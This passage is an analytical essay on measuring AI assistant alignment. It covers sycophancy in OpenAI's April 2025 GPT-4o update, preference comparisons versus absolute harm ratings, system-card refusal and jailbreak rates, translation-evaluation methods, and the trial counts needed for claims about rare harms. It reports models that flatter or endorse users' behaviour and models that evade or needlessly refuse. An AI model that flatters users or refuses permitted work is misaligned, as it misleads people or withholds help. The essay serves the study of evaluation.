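Several of OpenAI's later system cards give no separate score for sycophancy. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) instead covers mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which simulated users react to what the model writes over a long conversation. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for that August's updates, use the same approach.

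The simulated-user tests measure an acceptability rate, the share of responses in deliberately difficult conversations that comply with OpenAI's policies. They cover some of the most serious harms of sycophancy, but they would probably not detect a model that praised every business plan, because a user can get bad business advice without becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

OpenAI also uses A/B tests to estimate how often bad responses occur in real conversations. The GPT-5.1 card warns that these estimates are very uncertain, because the tests are fairly small and bad responses are rare. If a serious problem affects one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it, even though the same sample would be large enough to show a clear preference for one version.

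The August 2026 card shows how this uncertainty can affect a release. In conversations with simulated users, the share of acceptable responses about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model, noting that online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses. Unlike in April 2025, it relied on a measure of the model's behaviour rather than on whether users liked the model. Still, finding no increase is weak evidence if the online tests were too small to detect one.

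### The case for listening to users

User approval is still useful evidence. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and users know best whether a response dealt with their problem. User complaints also exposed the sycophancy within two days, after the update had passed OpenAI's own checks.

Following a written standard more strictly may make an assistant less pleasant without making it more useful. In Naveed and Fain's writing study, the objective version was more accurate under pressure, but the people who used it were less satisfied, and the emails they wrote with its feedback were not significantly better than the others. That accuracy could matter much more on a medical question.

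Some users value the behaviour that others call sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the user discussions it studied. One came from a mental health professional who defended ChatGPT's affirming approach. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the model's remaining fans objected that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, but Fortune estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people.

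OpenAI had similar concerns about warmth. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end, so the company still had a commercial reason to give people a chatbot they enjoyed.

Warmth and sycophancy are not the same, however. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the response separately from its advice. Endorsing people's behaviour had a significant effect on whether they thought they were in the right and whether they were willing to make amends, but a warm, human-like style did not. This suggests that a developer could give users the friendlier assistant they want without having it approve of everything they do.

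Expert impressions also have weaknesses. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting test results over its testers' doubts, but that is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 of the 10 bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of the updates they doubted would be bad.

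OpenAI's account does not give the real rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how seriously it should have taken the testers' unease. Their unease was at least a reason to test for sycophancy before launch, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on such tests.

Lambert suggests that the withdrawn update may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI did not break down the trial results by type of conversation, so the published evidence can't rule this out. If Lambert is right, the users who preferred the update may have been right that it handled their own requests better, while people who asked it about their beliefs, relationships or plans received much worse advice.

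## Anthropic's measurements of helpfulness and harm in 2022

OpenAI's April 2025 trial recorded how much people liked the update, but not how sycophantic it was. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports both preference and harm for a single family of models. It gives Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, based on people's comparisons, and a separate absolute score for harmfulness.

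As training went on, a model trained only to be helpful did better in helpfulness comparisons, but its absolute harmfulness score got worse. A model trained to be both helpful and harmless improved on the absolute harmfulness score, but late in training it did worse in harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic had told the people comparing answers to mark down evasive ones, which probably explains the late decline.

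### The models and the measurements

The main models were the same size and differed mostly in the feedback they learned from. The helpful-only model learned from crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful of two answers. The HH model ("helpful and harmless") also learned from crowdworkers' choices about harm. For the RL-CAI model, people judged helpfulness, but a language model judged harm, using 16 written principles that Anthropic called a constitution. In each case, Anthropic trained a reward model, which it called a preference model, on the choices and then used it for reinforcement learning.

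To get the Elo scores, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their answers at each step. It collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots that differed in type, size and stage of training. If the harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 680, enough to measure a win rate to within about 4 percentage points.

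The absolute score came from an earlier project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In 38,961 conversations, 324 crowdworkers tried to make a model say harmful things. Each conversation involved only one model, and the worker rated the attempt afterward from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict this rating from the whole conversation, then used it to score each snapshot's answers to 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 answers per prompt.

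The original ratings were rough. When three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted only whether each rating was at least 3. Bai and colleagues also warn that workers may have used the scale differently.

The average score doesn't show how many answers were harmful. An average of 1 could mean that a quarter of them were very harmful or that all were slightly harmful.

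### More helpful and more harmful

The helpful-only model's comparison results and absolute score differ in the quality measured as well as the method, so they don't clearly show a split between wins and ratings. In the comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, while the absolute score measured harm. A model that becomes more willing to do what people ask will help more with ordinary requests and also with dangerous ones, such as a question about how to make anthrax. If Anthropic had also asked people to rate helpfulness on a fixed scale, those ratings would probably have risen too.

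The harmlessness comparisons support this explanation, because the two methods gave consistent results when both measured harm. The helpful-only model's harmlessness Elo fell late in training as its absolute score worsened.

### Less harmful, but losing more comparisons

The methods disagreed about the HH model.

| Model | Harmlessness comparisons | Absolute harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Elo fell late in training | Got worse |
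| HH | Elo fell late in training | Improved |
| RL-CAI | Significantly better than the other two | Improved |

The HH model shows the reverse pattern, winning fewer comparisons but being rated better. Bai and colleagues suspect that it became increasingly evasive, answering provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". These answers are harmless, so they do well on the absolute score. But when two answers were about equally harmless, crowdworkers were told to choose the more thoughtful and transparent one. The RL-CAI model was almost never evasive, and it did well on both measures.

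Results from an earlier study also support this. The helpful-only and HH models were much further apart in harmlessness Elo in that study, where workers were not told to penalise evasive answers. Between the two studies, Anthropic also changed the company that supplied the workers and improved the underlying models, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

The two measurements also used different prompts. Workers making comparisons wrote their own prompts and could adapt them to the model's replies, while the absolute score always used the same 64 prompts. The HH model may have developed weaknesses that the workers found but the fixed prompts did not expose. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of workers and telling only one group to penalise evasiveness.

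Ganguli and colleagues found a conflict between comparisons and ratings in the other direction. They scored their conversations with a preference model trained on workers' choices of the more harmful of two answers. On this score, models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The workers' ratings of their success at provoking such answers showed no clear trend with size, even with more than 2,200 conversations for each size.

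Training rewarded these models for high preference-model scores, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that a system trained on comparisons improved much more in comparisons than in ratings.

### How instructions about refusals change the result

Suppose an early version of a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 provocative prompts and politely explains why it won't help with the other 80. A later version answers all 100 with "I can't answer that". The share of harmful answers falls from 20% to zero. In side-by-side comparisons, the later version wins on the 20 prompts where the early one was harmful, but the results on the other 80 depend on whether workers prefer a flat refusal to a polite explanation.

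| What workers do when both answers are harmless | Later version's wins | Its lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the flat refusal three times out of four | 80 | 241 |
| Choose at random | 60 | 70 |
| Always choose the explanation | 20 | −241 |

The answers are the same in every row, yet the later version goes from a clear lead to an equally large deficit.

Anthropic's earlier instructions to workers probably taught the HH model to be evasive. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that workers collecting data on harm picked the *more* harmful of two answers, which then continued the conversation. A flat refusal would rarely be the more harmful answer, so a model could easily score well by refusing. The data showed models what to avoid, but after the first turn it gave them no examples of a sophisticated reply to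 a harmful request. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Penalising evasiveness was reasonable because Anthropic wanted models to explain their objections, but it meant that the harmlessness score no longer measured harm alone. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a drop in one model's helpfulness also lowered its harmlessness score, because workers again had instructions to penalise evasiveness. A version trained with helpfulness data was nearly as harmless as the RL-CAI model, despite having no explicit harmlessness training. A low score in these comparisons could therefore mean that a model was unhelpful rather than dangerous.

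One chart in the 2023 study sets the zero of its Elo scale at the response "I can't help you with that." This gives zero a clearer meaning than setting it at the average of the tested models would. But a score above zero doesn't mean an answer is as safe as a flat refusal, because the answer can win the comparison by being more helpful and still be more dangerous.

### Harm rates in recent system cards

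Anthropic now reports separate rates for harmful answers and needless refusals. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) defines the harmless response rate as the share of harmful requests where the model's answer did not assist the harm, and the over-refusal rate as the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined. Both tests use single prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages.

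The table gives results for models used through Anthropic's programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and on the claude.ai website with one.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
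| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

A model's harm rate depends on its instructions as well as the model itself. Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the four models on the API, but was almost level with the best on claude.ai. Its system prompt cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, but also led to a few more needless refusals.

Harm ratings also depend on how strict the grading is. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively and counted many answers as failures because they contained practical details, even when they discouraged drug use. Someone following the 2022 instructions might have preferred such an answer to a flat refusal if they thought both were harmless.

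The harmless-response rate and the over-refusal rate can together show whether a model refuses too much, but they don't measure whether it explains its refusals. A model that replied to every harmful request with "I can't answer that" would score 100% on harmless responses, and the missing explanations wouldn't affect its over-refusal rate, which covers only acceptable requests.

Longer conversations are a harder test. In child safety tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user persisted. Anthropic grades these conversations with a different rubric for each kind of risk and warns against comparing scores across risks.

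Anthropic's policy experts also compared Fable 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5. They judged the two comparable in most policy areas, with improvements in some respects and modest declines in others. Yet on single harmful requests through the API, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 2.91% to 5.33%. This doesn't contradict the experts' verdict, since they also considered longer conversations, but a reader given only the verdict would have missed the increase. The card's section on professional work, which includes GDPval-AA, also still uses comparisons.

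OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases where the model's answer and actions don't break OpenAI's safety policies. The main tests are difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra at least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. It also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive warnings. Anthropic's over-refusal rate doesn't count excessive warnings if the model still answers.

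OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. This method can also exaggerate how safe a new model is compared with an old one. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one could score 100%.

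The same caution applies to jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, attacking models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were expected to do worse. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, some of the 32.5-point gap comes from the choice of prompts.

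Google publishes changes in its safety scores instead of the scores themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card reports a score 1.17 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash's on an automated test of text safety, where lower is better. It describes the two models as performing similarly overall. An increase of that size would more than double the rate of policy violations if the older model's rate was 1%, but would hardly change it if the rate was 30%.

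Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also reports changes from the previous model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card compares that model with 3.7 Flash and again describes the two as similar. Small changes can add up when each model is compared only with the one before. Ten rises of 1.17 points would add nearly 12 points to the rate, even if each new model seemed similar to the last.

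## Which measure a claim about alignment should rest on

The claim that a new model is "better aligned" needs different evidence depending on whether the developer means that people like the model more, that it improves on the last one, that it follows its written rules, or that it seldom does serious damage.

| Claim | What could support it | What could refute it | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
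| People prefer this model | A win rate above 50% among people like its users | A win rate below 50% in a fair sample | The opponent, the judges, the treatment of ties, and how often both answers were bad |
| It is better aligned than its predecessor | Wins over the predecessor under a stated standard, or a higher pass rate on that standard | Losses under that standard, or more frequent serious failures | Both models' pass rates and the size of the worst losses |
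| It follows its written specification | A high pass rate on criteria drawn from the specification | More verified violations than the claim allows | The rules covered, the choice of prompts, the judge's error rate, and needless refusals |
| It rarely causes serious harm | Few or no serious failures in a large sample of realistic use | More failures than the claimed rate allows | The number of trials, the definition of serious harm, and how many failures the judge misses |

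A claim that a model has improved is the easiest to misread. A new model can beat its predecessor and still be unsafe, or break its rules less often but more seriously. A developer who claims an overall improvement has to explain how it weighs many small gains against a few serious failures. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had evidence that users liked the new version, but none of its release tests measured whether the model flattered them too much.

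### The case for comparisons

People tend to compare answers more consistently than they rate them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a 2007 study in which people agreed more with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, when they ranked translations than when they scored them on a fixed scale. Ratings can be erratic even for a trivial answer, as in an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) where the same non-answer got a 91 and a 50.

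Ratings also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users gave 44% of their rated conversations with a dialogue system a 5, the highest score. An expert reviewed 50 of those conversations and rated 27 of them 4 or lower.

Some of the advantage of comparisons comes from seeing two answers together, even when the judge doesn't have to choose between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. The table shows how well the translators agreed about which of two translations was better, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

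| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing between two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but it missed subtle differences. Marking errors in two translations side by side gave the best agreement and still produced a separate score for each translation.

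Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that average ratings can misstate what people prefer. They treat each model as a lottery whose prizes are its answers. A judge who rates answers is estimating the value of each prize, and the mean rating estimates the value of the lottery. The model with the higher mean is the one the judge prefers only if the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher average value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose this way, on some scale of values, if their preferences meet four conditions:

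- Completeness: for any two models, the judge either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A's and C's answers is exactly as good as B's.
- Independence: mixing the same share of a third model's answers into both A and B doesn't change which of the two the judge prefers.

Independence is doubtful for AI assistants. Suppose model A averages 8 out of 10 and model B averages 7. Both then start answering 1% of requests with racist abuse, which scores 0. The averages become 7.92 and 6.93, so A still leads by about a point. But a company that can't release either model may no longer care which is better.

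A judge who meets all four conditions must also treat the steps on the scale as equal and avoid losing information by rounding. Rounding to whole numbers can give the better model the lower mean, as in the earlier example of coarse scales. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen only when the true averages are within a point of each other, but successive models are often that close.

Averaging scores across judges requires the judges to agree on the best and worst possible answers and to give those answers the same scores. If one judge uses only scores from 40 to 60 and another uses the whole range from 0 to 100, the second judge's preferences count about five times as much.

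These are objections to average ratings, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't recommend win rates either. They note that if a model sometimes fails catastrophically, people may like it less even though it wins over half of its comparisons. They propose asking people about whole systems instead. In their experiment, 90 crowdworkers each read five stories by each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five by human writers, then estimated the probability that one writer was better than another.

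The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The probability estimates matched all five expectations, while ratings of single stories matched only two. But the expectations came from model size and earlier studies, so the experiment had no independent measure of which stories were better.

Judging whole systems is a good basis for the claim that people prefer a model, because each person decides how much a bad answer should count. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't measure how strong the preference is. It is also a poor way to find rare failures. Someone who reads five answers has a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers.

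### The case for stated criteria

A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know how often the assistant's answers are safe, regardless of which rivals it beats. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) makes a similar distinction: research contests mainly need to rank systems, so they can do without a meaningful absolute score, but Microsoft used direct ratings of quality when deciding whether to ship a translation system.

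In the strictest form of this approach, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies this rule to 70 requests about spreadsheets, with an average of about 11 criteria each. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. The professionals who wrote the requests started from work that AI models had failed to do for them, so these rates don't estimate success on ordinary spreadsheet tasks.

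In one task, the user wanted the codes that a medical dataset uses for housebound patients, among others. GPT-6 Astra gave three correct codes and left out five, so a search using its list could miss patients. In another task, it recommended two products as ready, although the workbook showed only one had clearance. Either answer could win a comparison against a worse answer.

Strict grading also prevents a model from scoring well by writing very little. About a third of the criteria either forbid a particular error or apply only to items the answer includes. An empty answer would meet all of these but would never pass a whole task.

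Strict grading, which passes a task only if every criterion is met, is less reliable when there are many criteria. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind test of professional work with about 71 criteria per task. They chose not to report a strict pass rate because one minor omission or one mistake by the AI judge could fail an entire task. When they checked the judge against human experts, it wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the work had met. If such errors are independent, perfect work would pass all 71 criteria only 22% of the time, compared with 79% for a task with 11 criteria.

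Singh, Yogin and colleagues instead report the weighted share of criteria met, with weights from 1 to 5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3%. But missing one criterion of the highest weight typically lowers a piece of work's score by less than 3%, even if the omission makes the work useless. An evaluator could require every criterion with a weight of 5, about three per task, and report the weighted share for the rest. The same judge would then wrongly fail about 7% of perfect work.

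No scoring rule can make up for a missing criterion, but comparisons can help find it. When judges repeatedly prefer an answer that meets fewer criteria, the evaluator can read those pairs to work out why. The judges may have noticed a fault in the other answer that the criteria should cover, or they may have liked a confident tone.

People can also apply the same written standard very differently. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had two groups mark errors in the same machine translations under the same instructions. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other marked 1.00. If a passage had to be free of errors to count as acceptable, the two groups would have produced very different acceptability rates.

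### The case for fixed references

A comparison with a fixed reference can support claims about both rank and level, as the Remote Labor Index's automation rate does. It can support a claim about level only if the reference itself is acceptable and judges never prefer a dangerous answer because it reads better.

The choice of reference also matters. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for seven machine systems and three human translations in a 2020 contest to translate news from English into German. The table shows how many of the seven systems would have beaten each human translation.

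| Human translation | Systems ahead in the contest's official ratings | Systems ahead when professionals marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| P, a deliberately free paraphrase | 7 | 0 |

An evaluator using the official ratings could have concluded that machines were worse or better than people, depending on which translation served as the reference. The official raters were a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues suggest that non-experts favour literal translations, which are easier to check, while professionals could see that the paraphrase was correct.

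A reference can also bias a judge against good answers that differ from it. This is less of a problem when the judge knows the subject well enough to assess both answers independently. Several references for each prompt would also help, but collecting them would take more work.

### What machine translation tried

Machine translation researchers have been changing their minds about these methods for 20 years. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual shared task in which teams translate the same texts and people judge the results.

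| Period | Main human evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Ratings of accuracy and fluency on a 5-point scale |
| 2008–2016 | Ranking translations of the same sentence |
| From 2017 | Rating one translation at a time from 0 to 100 |
| By 2025 | Marking errors, then rating from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Marking and rating several translations shown together |

Ranking replaced the early ratings because it took less effort and people agreed more often. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. In a 2016 trial, organisers tested direct ratings alongside ranking. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) reported correlations of 0.92 to 0.997 between the system scores from the two methods. Direct ratings seemed to take at most half as long as ranking, and crowdworkers who knew only English could rate translations into English.

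WMT therefore gave up ranking partly because ratings produced nearly the same order more efficiently. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) also lists the measurement of absolute quality as an advantage of ratings. But the official ranking used little of that information, because the organisers corrected for strict and lenient judges by subtracting each judge's mean from the scores and dividing by the judge's standard deviation. A score of zero then meant average for that judge, much as zero on a Bradley–Terry scale can mean average for the models on the list.

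The organisers also knew that judges "calibrate" their use of the scale to the quality they see. They put translations from every system into each batch so that this would affect all systems equally. That made the ranking fairer, but a score of 70 could still mean different things in different years.

Crowdsourced ratings were cheap, but many of the raters were unreliable. In 2018, the organisers hid damaged translations among the real ones and kept only the judges who consistently scored the damaged ones lower. Among crowdworkers, 37% passed, compared with 93% of researchers.

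Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators mark every error in the leading 2020 entries. A major error counted 5 points, most minor errors counted 1, and a passage too garbled to mark counted 25. From Chinese to English, one human translation rose from last of nine in the official ranking to second of ten. Other professionals, who only rated passages from 0 to 6, also put the human translations first and ranked the systems in much the same order. Much of the correction therefore came from using experts rather than from marking errors.

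The error points don't directly measure harm either. The researchers gave a major error 5 points because that weight produced stable rankings that still separated the systems. Someone translating medicine labels might reasonably count one changed dose as worse than a hundred awkward phrases.

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that full error marking could cost up to about ten times as much per passage as a direct rating. Their cheaper method drops the error categories. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, then give the passage an overall score with the marks in view. The resulting ranking of systems agreed with an earlier expert evaluation on 94.9% of pairs, more often than direct ratings did. The overall scores also matched the expert ranking better than scores calculated from the marked errors, so the annotators' final judgment added information that the marks didn't contain.

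In 2025, the budget still limited human evaluation, typically to 18 systems per language pair, and automatic scores decided the ranking of the rest (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad ones, and to show annotators several translations together. According to *In the Blind* (2026), that year's annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems, 49.1% of them major, whereas a ranking would not have recorded how serious the errors were.

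In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this side-by-side method on English-to-Japanese translations. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The systems' scores changed, though their order changed little.

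| Translations on screen | Best system's mean score when shown alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weakest system's mean score, Laniqo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 85.4 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 66.0 |

The instructions describe 45 to 60 as "acceptable" but in need of substantial revision, and 65 to 80 as "good". Showing annotators a second translation moved the weakest system from one level to the other. The written descriptions did not keep annotators to a fixed standard, so scores are comparable only when annotators see the same number of translations. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a stronger translation on the same screen slightly lowered the scores of the others.

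Chatbots are harder to evaluate this way. An annotator can check each phrase of a translation against the source text, but a request for advice may have many good answers with almost no sentences in common. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept average ratings for translation under certain conditions, because evaluators can show every annotator an example of a correct translation and a bad one. They don't think this works for open-ended writing.

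### How many trials a claim about rare harm needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, an evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,750 trials in total if one failure occurs.

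A model can satisfy the claim and still miss this target. One that fails once in 2,000 requests has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Seven or more failures in 3,000 trials would be good evidence against the claim, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have that many only about 3% of the time. One to six failures would be inconclusive.

The calculation assumes the developer ran one test and reported it. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests still has a 5% chance of a clean run. A developer who tests ten such models has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean run.

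The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If the model fails on every wording of a scenario or on none, the 3,000 prompts amount to only 30 trials, and a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Judges' mistakes make testing take more work. The AI judge in *MKA* passed 7.1% of the criteria that human experts had marked as failed. If a judge missed that share of harmful answers, a clean run would need about 3,200 trials instead of 3,000. False alarms are a bigger problem. A judge that wrongly failed 2.1% of safe answers would flag about 63 out of 3,000, and people would have to check each one.

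It takes far more trials to show that a rare failure has become rarer. If the rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, an evaluator needs about 47,000 trials of each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A win rate alone puts no upper limit on how many of a model's answers are harmful. A model could win all 3,000 comparisons with harmful answers if its opponent's answers were worse. If the opponent never gave a harmful answer and judges always chose a safe answer over a harmful one, every harmful answer would lose. Even then, a model that won 70% of comparisons, with no ties, could have given harmful answers in the other 30%.

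### How to investigate a split result

When a new version wins more comparisons than the old one but gets lower ratings, a developer who has kept the old version's answers can use four checks to narrow down the cause.

| Check | Informative result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rate old and new answers again, blind and mixed, with the same raters and prompts | The fall in ratings disappears | Stricter raters or harder prompts in the later test |
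| Measure the size of each win and loss | The losses are much larger than the wins | A few bad failures outweigh many small gains |
| Compare both versions with the same fixed reference | The gain in wins disappears | A weaker opponent in the later test |
| Have some judges state their criteria before comparing | Their verdicts shift to the old version | Other judges overlooked those criteria or gave them less weight |

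The mixed test should come first because it rules out several explanations at once. Suppose raters gave the old version 7.8 in March and the new one 7.4 in September, on the same prompts. If the old answers average 7.1 in the mixed test and the new ones 7.4, the fall came from a stricter standard, and the new version is better by 0.3 points. If the old answers score 7.8 again, the standard hasn't changed and the new version is worse.

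The 2018 translation contest had a useful design. Some batches of 100 translations included 10 exact repeats, 10 damaged copies and 10 human translations. Repeats show whether a rater is consistent, and damaged copies show whether the rater notices failures. Bojar and colleagues kept repeats at least 40 items apart so judges would be less likely to remember their earlier score. They also warned that putting rival translations of one sentence in the same batch could encourage judges to compare them. A mixed test should therefore spread out the old and new answers to each prompt.

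If the conflict remains, the evaluator can count the prompts on which each version has the higher rating. Suppose the new version won 60 of 100 comparisons and also has the higher rating on about 60 prompts, but its mean rating is lower. Its losses must then be larger on average than its wins. Specialists should read the worst losses and a sample of the wins, since a winning answer can also be unusable. If the old version has the higher rating on most prompts, the size of the losses can't explain the conflict, because people are judging the answers differently when they compare them than when they rate them.

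The fixed reference matters most when the two versions faced different opponents. A new version may have won 60% of its comparisons against this year's rival, while the old one won 50% against last year's. If both win 55% against the same set of professional answers, the new version's higher win rate probably came from facing a weaker rival. Raters should also check that the professional answers are acceptable, because otherwise the result shows only which version is better.

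In the last check, two randomly chosen groups judge the same pairs, but only one group writes down its criteria first. This experiment could have explained the change between the two TREC batches. The evaluator should let judges depart from their written criteria, as Kocmi and colleagues did with overall scores, in case an answer has a fault or strength that nobody anticipated.

A third group could rate both answers while seeing them together. If its ratings favour the new version, as the comparisons did, seeing the other answer probably changed people's verdicts. If its ratings favour the old version, as the separate ratings did, people's verdicts probably changed because they had to choose.
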